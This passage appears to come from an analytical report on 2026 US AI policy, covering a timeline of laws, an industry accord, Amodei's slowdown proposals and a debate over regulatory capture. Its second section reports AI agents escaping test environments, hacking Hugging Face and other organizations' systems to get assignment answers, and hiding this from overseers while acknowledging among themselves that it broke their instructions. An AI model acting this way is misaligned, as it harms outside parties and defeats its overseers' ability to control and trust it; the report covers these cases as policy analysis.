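| 6 July | | Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| By 6 August | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported incidents in which models got into outside systems | |
| August | | White House finalizes its voluntary testing framework |
| 3 September | | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| Mid-September | | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
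| 29 September | *The New York Times* reports on ignored warnings at OpenAI | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |
| 30 November | | Amodei outlines a law with a power to stop training |
| 3 December | | Task force and companies set dates for the accord |

The incidents with AI agents are the most likely cause of the September proposals. In the case Sanders and Casar cited, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it violated their instructions. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. The accord's commitment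 that models should not hack systems in unintended ways is hard to explain without these events.

The incidents of that summer came too late to explain the Illinois vote or Anthropic's June proposal. Mythos could have influenced both, but according to Amodei, Anthropic had supported the Illinois bill since early in the year. The model had a clearer effect in Congress, where Representative Lori Trahan wrote that its announcement led her to support the Great American AI Act, a bill that also overrides some state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had spent months trying to find a Democrat who would accept such a bill, according to LawAI.

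Basu describes the *Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of these warnings only on the day of the accord, so the report could not have prompted it. But the report weakens the companies' case for policing themselves, because the accord relies heavily on executives taking internal teams' warnings seriously.

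Public opinion had favoured strict rules long before 2026, as the polls on licensing and SB 1047 showed. The issue may matter more to voters now, but that is difficult to separate from their other worries about AI. Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Amodei regards hostility to data centres as largely an expression of broader economic anxiety. These victories are weak evidence of how voters feel about testing frontier models.

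The November elections came after nearly all the new demands, so they cannot have caused the accord, the ban or Amodei's call for a slowdown, though politicians and companies may have expected the result and prepared for it. Amodei demanded a power to stop training after the vote, but he had already suggested in September that governments should help set the pace. The elections probably matter more for what becomes law, but Trump can veto whatever a Democratic Congress passes.

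The dates make it more likely that advocates asked for more because of new evidence about risks than because the politics had improved. This is evidence against the view that they supported the earlier transparency laws purely as a tactic, though that could still be true of those who, like Anthropic on liability, had wanted more from the start.

### "Regulatory capture" from two directions

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, also asked who would benefit most from the proposed rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Critics of licensing had also accused Altman of regulatory capture in 2023.

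Some people who want stricter regulation share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in September that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and did not want the industry to regulate itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to claim that no regulation was necessary, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

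A slowdown would suit a company that is ahead, and a large developer can afford inspectors more easily than a new competitor can. But a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient federal law that overrides the states and protects it from lawsuits. Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. The June thresholds also exempt small developers. Sacks's objection is strongest on who writes the rules, and Congress could address it by taking the proposal and drafting the details without Anthropic.

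Other safety advocates accepted voluntary action as a stopgap. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. They said they did not see the agreement as a replacement for state, federal or international action, but expected AI to advance faster than legislators could act. Their position differs from Sacks's view of the accord, although they and Sacks both support promises that no court can enforce.

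The opposition had also become less united. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Two days after the midterms, the industry group Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). This may be a concession to the incoming majority, or it could be the industry's old request for a single national rule, since a federal standard might replace stricter state ones.

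### Did "safety" return?

The word "safety" returned more to official speech than to official names. Illinois put "Safety" in the title of its act, as New York had done. The companies that signed the accord agreed to develop best practices for AI safety, and the White House said in December that their auditors would "monitor model safety". At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat next to Trump and said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Nineteen months earlier in Paris, Vice President Vance had said he had not come to talk about safety.

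But the accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", the US institute did not get its old name back, and the Great American AI Act does not use the word "safety". The people with the strongest demands also preferred other terms. Amodei wrote about "pacing" the frontier, and Sanders and Casar wrote about machines that humans cannot control. The Commerce Department had kept testing models after it dropped "safety" in 2025, while the White House used the word freely in 2026 for promises that it had no power to enforce.
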